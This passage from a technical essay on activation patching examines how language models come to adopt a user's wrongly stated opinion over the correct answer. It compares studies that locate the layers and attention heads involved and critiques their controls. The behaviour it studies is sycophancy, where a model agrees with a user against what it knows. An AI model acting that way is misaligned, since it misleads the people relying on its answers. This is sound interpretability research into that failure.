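This gives a false diffuse picture, because the ranking shows only weak edges when one edge at two positions matters most.

Adding up scores can also rank many small effects above one large effect:

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Sum | Largest effect |
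|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| E | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 10 | 2 |
| F | +1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 9 | 2 |

If the answer depends mainly on edge D at position 1, the sum again makes a localized process look diffuse, since E and F act weakly across the whole prompt. But if the process consists of small effects at many positions, the same sum can make it look localized, because edge E's total of 10 looks like one strong connection at a single site.

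Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on the name task in GPT-2 small. For cancellation, they compared a ranking that ignored the signs of scores with one that let opposite scores cancel within each prompt. For the second problem, they compared the sum of the absolute effects with the largest effect at any position. The table shows how much of one list of top edges was missing from the other. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data.

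| Top edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Many small effects | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Each choice of ranking therefore changed about one in six of the top 1% of edges, over four times as many as a change of data did. More than 80% of these edges stayed the same, so adding up positions only partly distorts the result.

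The rankings alone don't show which edges the model's answer depends on. Haklay and colleagues tested circuits by removing everything outside them and checking whether what remained still gave the model's answer. On the year-completion task in GPT-2 small, circuits that separated positions did as well as circuits that didn't, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of that difference arises because a circuit without positions must include an edge at every position or at none. Patching the edges whose rankings differ, one position at a time, would be a more direct test.

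It also matters when scores are added across positions. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, keeps positions separate while searching for important features and adds up the scores only afterwards. Adding them makes the graphs about 12 times smaller for images and 6 times smaller for text. A feature with opposite effects at two positions may still get a misleadingly small total, but it stays in the graph. If the scores were added first, the search might miss it.

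Scores, like recoveries, can also cancel between prompts. The original prompt deserved the higher rating in half of the pairs that Feldhus and colleagues used, and the counterfactual prompt did in the other half. An edge that always helps set the rating would get scores of opposite sign in the two halves, so the researchers adjust the scores for each pair's direction before combining them.

A circuit that doesn't specify token positions can also hide differences between groups of prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for copying common and rare tokens in five Pythia models. The circuits contained different edges but worked about equally well on both kinds of token, so Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms. They note that the test didn't cover differences between token positions. The same edges could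 still act at different positions in the prompt.

### Must the labels match the model's own divisions?

Each way of handling unequal lengths relies on an assumption that researchers can test:

| Method | Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Discard unequal pairs | The remaining pairs are typical, and their tokens match one to one | Compare kept and discarded pairs, and print the aligned tokens |
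| Interpolate between anchors | Words at the same relative distance between anchors have the same role | Shift the alignment by one token and see whether the map changes |
| Label spans by role | Tokens in a span act together, and spans come in the same order | Split a span, and compare its summed score with the scores of its tokens |

A model may use anchors such as the headings TASK and ACTION in its own processing. Feldhus and colleagues found that renaming the prompt's field labels changed their circuits noticeably, while rewording the instructions changed them no more than using a different half of the data did. Two prompts with different headings could therefore give different maps even if their tokens align perfectly.

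The fixed order of spans limits which prompts one schema can cover. In the name task, the person who receives the object comes first in some sentences and second in others, and Haklay and colleagues had to treat these as separate datasets. One schema could cover both only by putting the two names in the same span, which would mix the effects of the right and wrong answers. Prompts with a misleading remark before the question would likewise need a separate schema from prompts with the same remark after it.

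Labels chosen by people can also divide the text where the model doesn't. In the year task, the human schema separates the century from the last two digits, as in 17 and 45. GPT-2 small's tokenizer makes the same split, but the Llama 3 tokenizer splits 1745 into 174 and 5, leaving no token boundary after the century. Llama 3 8B also failed the task completely, probably because the prompt ends with "17", which is an unusual first token for a year in that tokenizer.

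Even with GPT-2 small, the choice of spans affected the circuit. When Claude designed the schema without information about which tokens were important, it put all four digits of the first year in one span. Small circuits then matched the model's answers less well, but larger ones matched them better. When Claude had that information, it separated the last two digits, as the human schema does, and the results were about as good as with the human schema.

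On the name task in Llama 3 8B, the automatic schemas did slightly better than the human schema, though the difference was not clear when Haklay and colleagues repeated the procedure. They suggest that labels designed for GPT-2 small may not suit the larger model. On a test of gender bias in the same model, they generally found important components with fewer edges when they used the human schema.

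A span label therefore doesn't have to match the model's own division to give a useful circuit. A broad span can contain the decisive token along with others that matter less, and the circuit will still work if it keeps all of them. But a broad span is less precise. In the factual-recall example of "Windows Media Player", a single label for the whole name would include the decisive first word but wouldn't distinguish it from the other two. A researcher would have to score or patch the three words separately to identify it.

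## The layer at which a stated opinion displaces the correct answer

Suppose a model correctly answers a multiple-choice question with (D), helium. When the user asks the same question but adds "I believe the answer is (B)", the model switches to (B), hydrogen. Researchers call this sycophantic agreement. The added sentence makes the second prompt longer, but both prompts can end with the same words, so in most studies researchers patch only the last token to avoid having to match up the other token positions. They copy its state from the run without the opinion (the plain run) into the run with it (the opinion run), one layer at a time, and plot recovery of the correct answer against depth.

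Such a plot is easy to overinterpret. One study patched near the end of the model and concluded that late layers produce the model's agreement with the stated opinion. A later study with a better control found that the opinion affects the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer letter. Even that layer may not be where the model first goes wrong.

### A curve with both ends fixed

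The recovery curve starts at 0 and ends at 1 whether the opinion took effect in layer 2 or layer 30. Before the first layer, the last token has the same embedding in both runs (in models that add no position vectors), so patching it changes nothing and recovery is 0. After the last layer, its state alone determines the output, so recovery is 1. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, patched the last position in 18 models and described late patches as equivalent to hard-coding the source run's output.

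The rise between the two ends shows when the information that differs between the runs has reached the last token, but not where that information first went wrong. This is because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a component restored in a late layer was computed from clean versions of everything in the layers before it.

Consider two imaginary models. In model 1, the opinion changes the states of option (B)'s tokens at layer 9, marking it as the best option, and at layer 17 attention copies the letter of the marked option to the last token. In model 2, the options' states stay correct, but at layer 17 attention copies the letter straight from the user's sentence. Patching from the plain run into the opinion run would give these recoveries:

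| Patched state | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, after layer 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Last token, after layer 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Option tokens, after layer 12 | 1 | 0 |

Patching at the last token gives identical curves for the two models, and both curves suggest that the correct answer is displaced at layer 17. This is wrong for model 1, which had already lost the answer at layer 9 in a different part of the prompt. Only patching at the option tokens distinguishes the two models.

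In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found a real case that resembles model 1. They placed a persuasive passage before the answer options and replaced it with a neutral sentence in the source run. In Llama-3, one attention head in layer 17 copies whichever option it attends to. Restoring only this head's attention pattern raised the correct option's probability by 42.1 percentage points on average, compared with 47.3 for restoring its whole output. The head was therefore mostly copying as usual, but from the wrong option. Sun and colleagues traced the misdirected attention to earlier attention layers, which had changed the option tokens' representations after attending to keywords in the passage.

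Variengien and Winsor suspected something similar in Pythia-2.8b. They patched the last position between prompts with different questions and stories. From layer 15, the model answered the source prompt's question about the target prompt's story, but it showed no sign of this at layer 14. They thought it unlikely that one layer could process the question, and suggested that most of this processing happens earlier, at the question's tokens.

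A second curve, for the position where the information starts, can confirm such a handover. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies sums about weekdays in a Llama model, reports that patching the token of the starting day stops working after layers 15 to 17, and that the resulting day appears at the last token around layer 18. The handover can also be gradual. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which matches names with descriptions, recovery from patching the name tokens was 0.90 at layer 15, 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and about 0 at layer 24.

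The direction of patching matters too. Suppose the last token reads the opinion at layer 12 and again at layer 20, and either reading is enough to change the answer. The recoveries would be:

| Last token patched after | Plain state into opinion run | Opinion state into plain run |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 22 | 1 | 1 |

After a plain state is patched in at layer 14, the model reads the opinion again at layer 20. The first column therefore gives the layer of the last reading, and the second gives the layer of the first. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) acknowledges a related limit in Llama 3.1 8B. Patching the residual stream suggested that a switch was complete after layer 16, but could not show that layers 13 to 16 had brought the information in.

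### A patch at the end of the model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question, always naming a wrong option. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%.

Wang and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate state to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama, the answer preferences with and without the stated opinion separated around layers 16 to 19. They put the turning point at layer 19 in Llama and layer 22 in Qwen.

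To test for causation, Wang and colleagues patched one layer per model in both directions. They chose layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen, where they reported that the logit-lens outputs of the two runs differed most, though elsewhere in the paper they place Llama's peak around layer 23. In Llama, copying the state from the plain run into the opinion run reduced agreement by 36%, and copying the state from the opinion run into the plain run raised it to 47%. They concluded that late-layer representations cause the agreement.

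Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so if the patch replaced the output of layer 32 at the last token, it had to reproduce the source run's answer to every question. The reported numbers fit this. Copying in the opinion state should raise agreement to its usual level, and Llama agreed with users 46% to 49% of the time in three similar conditions where users also stated their expertise. If the 36% refers to percentage points, the opposite patch left agreement at around 11%. A model with no opinion in its prompt would also show around 11% agreement if it got a third of the questions wrong and spread its errors evenly over three wrong options.

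The effect sizes therefore probably measure how much the opinion changes Llama's answers, which the unpatched runs already show. They would be the same if the opinion had displaced the correct answer in layer 5. The Qwen patch is slightly more informative, since Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and one layer may still have run after the patch. A patch at Llama's turning point, layer 19, would have been a much better test because 13 layers would still have run after it.

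### When the opinion follows the options

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, patched further from the end. They used medical questions, put the misleading hint after the answer options, and presented it as coming from people of varying expertise. When the hint was attributed to a board-certified physician, the logit lens showed the wrong answer overtaking the right one at layer 17 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 28 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B.

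For each question, they subtracted the last token's state without the hint from its state with the hint, and added the difference to the run without the hint:

plain state + (hinted state − plain state) = hinted state

Adding a question's own difference between the hinted and unhinted states is the same as copying in the whole hinted state. It flipped 63% to 82% of the answers that the hint had flipped. These prompts contained no hint for later layers to use, so by that depth the last token's state usually held enough to change the answer by itself. Adding the average difference across questions flipped at most 7%, which suggests that the state carries something specific to each question.

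Joswin and colleagues go further and say that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the right answer at this layer. They trained classifiers on runs without the hint to read the right answer from the last token's state. In Gemma, on the questions where the hint flipped the answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after the crossover, below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

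A simpler explanation is that the classifiers may have learned to detect the model's choice, which matches the right answer on questions the model gets right unaided. Their failure would then show only that the choice had changed. Because the hint comes after the question and the options, the states at those earlier tokens are identical with and without it, including any information they hold about the right answer.

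### A control with swapped labels

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of an opinion from ordinary answer retrieval. (This is a different team from the one that sorted GPT-2's connections into AND and OR types.) They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Every prompt ended with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token gave the letter of its answer.

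A control prompt with no opinion swaps the labels of the correct option and a wrong one but keeps both options in their places in the list. Helium, the correct answer, is still fourth but is now labeled (B). The opinion run and the control run therefore both produce (B), while the plain run produces (D), but (B) is correct only in the control run. Copying the plain run's last-token states into the opinion run and the control run gives a recovery curve for each.

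In Llama, whose layers the study numbers from 0 to 31, recovery in the control stayed near 0 through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. Recovery in the opinion run began to rise around layer 12. Both curves are fixed to the same values at their ends, so the ends can't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that the last token first registers the opinion, and that this later biases which answer the model retrieves.

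They defined the critical layer as the last one at which the control's median recovery was below 0.1. The logit lens gives similar layers for the start of retrieval:

| Model | Critical layer | Right answer's probability there (chance is 0.25) | First layer where it exceeds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 0.23 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.31 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 0.21 | 28 |

Any threshold from 0.050 to 0.131 gives the same critical layers, and median recovery passes 0.66 within two layers of them. Recovery also rises sharply for individual questions, since none reaches 0.5 at or before the critical layer.

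The slower rise in the opinion run is harder to interpret, because averaging over questions can make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose recovery jumps from 0 to 1 at layer 12 on a fifth of the questions, at layer 13 on another fifth, and so on up to layer 16. The average would then climb by 0.2 per layer, even though each question had one decisive layer. Plotting recovery separately for each question would show whether this is happening.

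### What the control leaves open

The label swap changes the winning option's letter but not which option wins. An opinion changes both. The table compares the prompts, with one more possible control in the last row:

| Run | Letter given | Winning text | Its place in the list | Stated opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | D | helium | fourth | none |
| Opinion | B | hydrogen | second | B |
| Labels swapped | B | helium | fourth | none |
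| Texts swapped | B | helium | second | none |

Suppose that by layer 14 the last token stores the winning option's place in the list, and that the model looks up its letter at layer 17. Copying "fourth" from the plain run into the label-swapped run leaves the answer at (B), because the fourth option wins there too and is now labeled (B), so recovery is 0. Copying "fourth" into the opinion run replaces "second" and restores (D), so recovery is 1. The opinion curve would then rise before the control curve, as it did in Llama, even if the model had no separate step for registering opinions. The early rise would show that the model had already chosen the wrong option.

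There is some evidence that models choose an option before they find its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained classifiers on the states of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B and then reassigned the option letters. Just after the last option, the classifiers could still identify the winning option's position in the list from the middle-layer states, but not its new letter. The letter became readable later, close to the point where the model answers. Wong and colleagues warn that studies patching only the last token may miss a choice made earlier. They also cite work in which information about the winning option's position moves to the last token in middle layers.

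Swapping the two options' texts while leaving the labels in place would test this. Chen and colleagues already use such prompts to select questions, so adding this curve would need little new material. If the new curve also started to rise near layer 12, the early part of the opinion curve could reflect ordinary option choice. If it stayed flat until layer 17, the opinion's early effect would need its own explanation. Results from their classifiers on individual attention heads support a separate opinion signal, because the early heads strongly encoded the stated option but not the answer the model chose by itself.

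The opinion run also contains a sentence that the plain run lacks. Copying in the last token's state from the plain run removes everything that token took from the sentence, including the letter, the fact that the user has a view, and any effect of the shift in position. Comparing "I believe the answer is (B)" with "I believe the answer is (D)" would isolate the effect of the letter, but it would miss effects that an opinion has whichever letter it names. These two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so researchers could patch every position instead of only the last one.

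### Whether the two studies conflict

Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues agree where they measured the same thing. Using the logit lens on Llama, both found a late separation, at layers 16 to 19 in one study and from layer 17 in the other, though their layer numbering may differ by one. The logit lens can detect only information that is already in the form of an answer, so it would miss an opinion stored in any other form.

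The earlier study's patch at layer 32 tests whether the last state determines the answer, which it must, while the curve in Chen and colleagues' study shows the layer at which the last token begins to carry something that affects the answer. If the opinion arrives at layer 12, both experiments should give the results they did. The later study therefore contradicts only the claim that agreement originates in the late layers. Someone would have to run the full curve on the earlier study's prompts to find out where agreement originates in them.

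Layer 12 is also only where the opinion's effect reaches the last token. The opinion may have altered other tokens before that, as the persuasive passages did in Sun and colleagues' experiments. If the opinion acted only through what the last token had gathered by layer 16, just before retrieval, the opinion curve should show recovery close to 1 at that layer. Any shortfall would come from information that later layers still read from other tokens, such as altered option tokens or the opinion itself.

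### The questions that remain after screening

Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 questions from 15 subjects in science, medicine and engineering. They left out subjects that mainly need multi-step calculation. A question had to pass four tests:

1. The model answers correctly without an opinion.
2. It follows the right answer when that option exchanges labels with each of the three wrong ones.
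3. It follows the right answer when the options exchange texts instead.
4. At least one wrong opinion makes it prefer the named option to the right one.

With Llama, 32.8% of the questions that passed the first three tests also passed the fourth. When several opinions worked, Chen and colleagues used the one with the strongest effect.

The screening ensures that the model can answer the questions correctly and that all three runs give the letters the recovery formula assumes. But the curves cover only the third of these questions on which Llama adopted the stated opinion, and only the most effective opinion for each. On the other two thirds, the opinion may also reach the last token around layer 12 but fail to displace the correct answer. Patching those questions would show whether this happens.

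The second test keeps only questions where the model tracks labels reliably, which could make the control look sharper than it would on typical questions. The screening also excludes questions that the model gets wrong or is easily confused by, and a user's opinion might work differently on those.

Sun and colleagues patched only on questions that all four of their models answered correctly without persuasion. Wang and colleagues' agreement rates include questions the model would have got wrong even without the user's opinion, sometimes by choosing the option the user named. On those questions the opinion did not displace a correct answer, so a patch has none to restore.

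### Every matching token at every layer

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, went to the opposite extreme from patching a single token. They wanted to train models to respond in the same way with and without an irrelevant cue, and first used patching to check whether matching the internal states would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on MMLU questions with a misleading suggestion and overwrote its prompt states with those from the plain question:

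| Patch | Share of questions on which the model avoided agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Layer 20 only | 65% |
| All layers | 86% |

Irpan and colleagues describe the patched positions in two different ways. In the text, they write that they padded the shorter prompt on the left and patched every position. A figure shows them patching only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, which in their example include the whole question and its options because the suggestion comes first.

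Under either description, the all-layer patch includes the readout, so the first token of the reply must match the plain run. If that token is the answer letter, 86% is how often the model does not choose the named option when nobody has suggested it. That figure is plausible because the same model scored 58.6% on ordinary MMLU questions after consistency training. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would not choose any particular wrong option 86.2% of the time. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model reading the suggestion once patching stops and the reply begins.

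The layer-20 result suggests that the figure's description is correct. Replacing every position in layer 20 would be a complete cut and should also reproduce the plain run's first token. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports this result at every layer of SmolLM2-135M. In Gemma, the layer-20 patch closed only (65 − 49) / (86 − 49) = 0.43 of the gap. This is consistent with the suggestion's own states staying in place, where later layers could still read them. The answer letter may instead have come later in the reply, whose tokens could read the unpatched states in earlier layers.

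The experiment shows that undoing the changes in the prompt's states is enough to undo the agreement, which Irpan and colleagues needed to know before training a model to match the original states. But it can't show where the correct answer is lost. The all-layer patch would work equally well if one option token at layer 9 were responsible, or if hundreds of states each contributed a little. It works better than patching layer 20 alone, but that doesn't show that the process is spread over many layers, because a single decisive reading of the suggestion after layer 20 would produce the same gap.

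Irpan and colleagues also found that the model avoided agreement on 64.0% of questions when they trained all its layers and on 60.0% when they trained only the second half. They take this as a sign that the responsible circuitry isn't confined to later layers. But the difference is small, and the layers where training can correct the behaviour need not be the layers where it arises. A more direct test would restore activations at the question, the options, the instruction and the last token separately at each layer.

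## The attention heads found when the same pressure is worded differently

Patching the whole state at the last token shows the layer where a stated opinion begins to affect that position, but not which components bring it there. Only attention moves information between tokens, so researchers look for the responsible attention heads by patching them one at a time. Because the resulting list comes from one pair of prompts, another wording of the same pressure could give a different list. Chen and colleagues, whose September 2026 study produced the opinion and label-swap curves, found most of the same heads with other wordings in which the user names an answer, but fewer than half of them when the user only expresses doubt.

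### Patching one head at a time

Each attention head adds a vector to the residual stream at every position. Chen and colleagues replaced one head's vector at the last token of the opinion run with its vector from the plain run, and measured recovery. They did this for all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, then repeated it with the label-swapped run as the target. They ranked the heads separately in layers 0 to 16, before the model retrieves an answer letter, and in layers 17 to 31.

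Among the late heads, those with large effects in one contrast also had large effects in the other (r = 0.85). The study calls the strongest of these answer retrieval heads. Among the early heads the correlation was only 0.26, and some had large effects only when the target prompt contained an opinion. The study calls these opinion heads.

The correlation of 0.26 is weaker evidence than it looks. Copying the whole last-token state into the label-swapped run has almost no effect up to layer 16, so most individual early heads should have effects near zero there too. A correlation with values that are all near zero mostly measures noise. The stronger evidence is that some early heads have clear effects in one contrast and almost none in the other, but a head that marks the winning option's place in the list would show the same pattern.

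The study trained classifiers, known as probes, on each head's output, and the results count against that explanation. Probes on the opinion heads could identify the user's answer but identified the model's own choice poorly or not at all. Probes on the retrieval heads could identify whichever answer the model went on to give.

Copying a retrieval head's output between two unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion from the user, carried over the other question's wrong answer and made that answer more likely. Copying an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of this effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that opinion heads write a reference to the answer the user prefers, and that later heads use this reference to look up the answer in the prompt.

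They also ablated the opinion heads by setting their output to zero. Removing a single head raised accuracy under a misleading opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered plain accuracy by at most 6 points. Patching replaces only the part of a head's output that differs between the two runs, while ablation removes everything the head does, so the two methods can rank heads differently. Attention patterns can't replace either method. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a head that had no causal effect, even though its attention shifted more than any other head's under three kinds of sycophancy.

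### Wordings that name an answer

Chen and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching with other forms of pressure. In one, the model answered free-form trivia questions without option letters. In another, the user rejected the model's correct answer and proposed a different one. In a third, the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest element. The table compares the early heads in Llama.

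| Wording | Compared with | Correlation of head effects | Top-ten heads in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form question | original opinion prompt | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion in a second turn | original opinion prompt | 0.73 | 8 |
| Opinion that describes the answer | original opinion prompt | 0.86 | 8 |
| Doubt that names no answer | challenge that names one | 0.27 | 4 |

The free-form result shows that the heads do more than track option letters, and the description result shows that they do more than copy a word. The same early heads also carried the opinion across these three wordings in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

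Llama has 544 heads in layers 0 to 16, so two random sets of ten would share 0.18 heads on average. Eight is far above that, but the shortfall from ten is harder to interpret, because rankings also vary with the choice of questions. Feldhus and colleagues used resampling as the baseline for their text-rating circuits. On one task, the circuits found before and after rewording the instruction overlapped by 74.9%, compared with 65% to 70% for circuits from two halves of the original data. Their measure divides the shared connections by all connections in either circuit, and on that scale 8 of 10 shared heads is 8/12, or 67%. Ranking the heads separately on two halves of the opinion questions would show whether 67% is already the most overlap to expect.

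The circuit found for a task can change with the wording of the prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Noise in the method can't explain this difference, which a circuit averaged over all the templates would have hidden.

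### Doubt that names no answer

In the last row of the table, the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" instead of proposing an answer. The drop to four shared heads suggests a partly different mechanism, though four is still over twenty times the chance level. Restoring some heads moved the model away from the correct answer when the user had named an alternative, but toward it when the user had only expressed doubt.

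Probes could read the model's original, correct answer from several of these heads after doubt was expressed. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress that answer. This is plausible, but telling whether restoring a head raises the correct answer's logit or just lowers the revised answer's requires measuring the correct answer's logit separately.

Doubt overturned 38.6% of the eligible answers in Llama, 10.7% in Mistral and 0.8% in Gemma. That left only 12 usable questions for Gemma, too few for patching. The two kinds of pressure work on different sets of questions, so some of the difference between the head lists might come from the questions rather than the wording. Patching only the questions that the model gets wrong under both kinds of pressure would settle this.

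Testing only the original opinion prompt would not have shown that its heads carry over to descriptions but not to doubt. Results from one pair of prompts support a claim about that pair, and each successful rewording extends the claim only to the features it changed. In these experiments, the letters, the number of turns and the shared words all changed, but the user still named an answer. The results therefore support a claim about named opinions, not about social pressure in general.

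### Correct opinions against wrong ones

The choice of the other prompt matters too. Chen and colleagues contrast a wrong opinion with no opinion, while Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, contrasts it with a correct one. Both of Pandey's prompts say "I believe the answer to" a question is such-and-such, then ask "Am I correct?" Pandey ranks heads mainly by how much their output at the last token changes:

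score = length of (average output with wrong opinions − average output with correct opinions)

A second ranking of heads comes from comparing true and false statements that the model has to judge. Pandey calls this task factual lying, although the model isn't asked to deceive anyone. Across twelve models, the two rankings shared 40% to 87% of their top heads. Pandey concludes that a shared circuit serves both sycophancy and lying.

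Chen and colleagues object that heads found this way probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion. The formula supports their objection because it averages over many questions. If a head writes which answer the user named, that answer might be hydrogen for one question and Sydney for the next, so averaging removes most of the signal. The average keeps what the wrong opinions have in common, mainly that they are wrong. False statements differ from true ones in the same way, so we should expect some overlap between the rankings.

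| What a head writes | Wrong opinion against none, patched question by question | Wrong opinion against correct one, averaged over questions |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer the user named | can show up | mostly averages out |
| That the user has a view | can show up | cancels |
| That the user's claim is false | can show up | can show up |

Much of Pandey's evidence supports this reading. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads stayed the same when the true-or-false task was replaced with another task that required judging correctness, but only 5 did when the replacement required no such judgement. Silencing the shared heads in this model raised agreement with false opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging statements only changed from 69% to 70%. Silencing Chen and colleagues' opinion heads has the opposite effect on agreement, so the two studies seem to have found heads with different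 functions. Pandey describes the shared heads as carrying a signal that the statement is wrong, which is close to the objection's claim.

The results are less clear in other models. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads cut agreement by 61 percentage points instead of raising it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap depends heavily on the ranking method. When Pandey ranked heads by the size of the change in their output, 21 of the top 32 were shared, but ranking by patching gave only 3 of the top 15. The rankings can differ because a head's output can change a lot without much effect on the answer. Three shared heads is still more than the roughly 0.2 expected by chance, but it is weak support for a common circuit.

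A shared head can also do different jobs in the two tasks. Many of the heads that ranked highly for factual errors also ranked highly for contested claims with no correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. But the direction that separated agreement from disagreement on contested claims was nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors. Silencing the heads made Gemma-2-2B slightly more likely to agree with contested claims and Llama 3.3 70B slightly less likely.

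Chen and colleagues' patches could test the objection without new prompts. If a head carries the opinion, restoring its state from the plain run should move the model toward the correct answer. If the head signals that the user is wrong, restoring its state should remove that signal and move the model toward the wrong answer. In the second case, Pandey's heads should have negative recoveries in the opinion contrast, so a list of the ten heads with the most positive recoveries would omit them.

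In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) report less overlap between the heads linked to sycophancy and those linked to truthfulness. They applied pressure only by expressing doubt, and chose heads by how accurately a probe detected whether the model gave in. In Gemma 3 4B, 32% of the top 32 heads were also among the top heads for truthful answers, and the two sets of probe directions were slightly opposed on average (cosine −0.22). Pandey attributes the lower figure to differences in prompt format. The studies also differ in the kind of pressure and the way of choosing heads, so their percentages don't contradict each other.

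### From shared heads to heads that transfer

Counting shared heads is a weak test of whether two wordings use the same mechanism. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatically found circuit for the name task that contained at least 90% of the components in the known circuit, yet reproduced none of the model's behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit for recalling the first item in a prompt reproduced 93% of the behaviour on questions about that item, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45, not far below the 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

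Choosing heads using some wordings and patching them on another is more informative. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (October 2026) did this in *Many Biases, One Circuit* for four kinds of misleading cue in multiple-choice questions. They ranked heads on three cues, then patched the top eight together on questions where the fourth cue had overturned a correct answer. The table shows how many of these answers the patch reversed.

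| Cue left out of the ranking | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 90% | 75% |
| Prompt attributes a wrong earlier answer to the model | 98% | 60% |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 81% | 69% |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 93% | 69% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed 1% to 6% on average. This is strong evidence that the four cues share heads, but the shared heads may belong only to the last stage of answering. The main head in Llama is head 24 in layer 17, the same position as the head that copies the chosen option in Sun and colleagues' persuasion study of the earlier Llama 3. Any cue that changes the answer letter has to affect such a head, even if the cues act differently before that point. Gupta and colleagues also found influential heads in layer 15, which comes before answer retrieval in Chen and colleagues' account. Repeating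 the test with only the heads in layers 0 to 16 would show whether the cues share anything before retrieval.

### When patching reverses only a few answers

Gupta and colleagues found the heads using multiple-choice questions, then patched the same heads on open trivia questions where the user stated a wrong belief. In Gemma-2-2b, this reversed 15.6% of the 154 overturned answers, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed four of the 56 overturned answers (7.1%), only one more than the best random set.

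It would be easy to conclude that open questions use a different or more diffuse mechanism. But a low figure like this has several possible causes:

- **The heads may handle letters.** When the questions kept their options but the cue and the answer used the option's text instead of its letter, the patch reversed only 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2b and 15% in Llama. Much of the loss therefore appears before the questions become open.
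- **The heads may work against each other.** In Llama, patching only the heads that the study calls writers reversed ten answers. Adding the readers, which attend mainly to the suggested letter, reduced this to four. The low total hides a larger effect from part of the set.
- **The patch may fall short of a reversal.** Counting reversed answers gives no credit to a patch that closes half of the gap. Recovery in logit difference would.
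- **Other heads, or other positions, may carry the rest.** The patch covers a few heads at one token, and the belief can influence the answer by other routes.

An experiment by Gupta and colleagues in Gemma-2-2b suggests that the decisive tokens are easier to locate than the heads that attend to them. When they blocked attention to the six tokens that the main writer head attended to most, the model gave the correct free-form answer in 88.0% of cases, compared with 87.0% when they blocked the exact words of the suggested answer. A map of heads could show the effect spread across many heads here, even though the misleading information comes from a few tokens.

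Chen and colleagues' correlation of 0.85 for free-form questions can be consistent with the weak result in Llama, even though both studies used trivia questions from the same source, because a correlation ignores the overall size of the effects. If three heads have recoveries of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 in one format and 0.020, 0.010 and 0.005 in another, the correlation is exactly 1, although the effects are ten times smaller in the second format. The correlation also covers only early heads, while Gupta and colleagues' set includes late ones that may be specific to letters. Patching the opinion heads together on the trivia questions and reporting recovery would show how much of the effect they account for there.

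### Few heads in one model, more in others

Chen and colleagues restored the opinion heads cumulatively, starting with the one with the largest effect, to see how widely the opinion signal is spread. Before patching, the model followed the opinion on every question in the set.

| Model | Heads restored | Questions on which the model still followed the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 13.5% |
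| Mistral 7B | 10 | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 23.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 13.1% |

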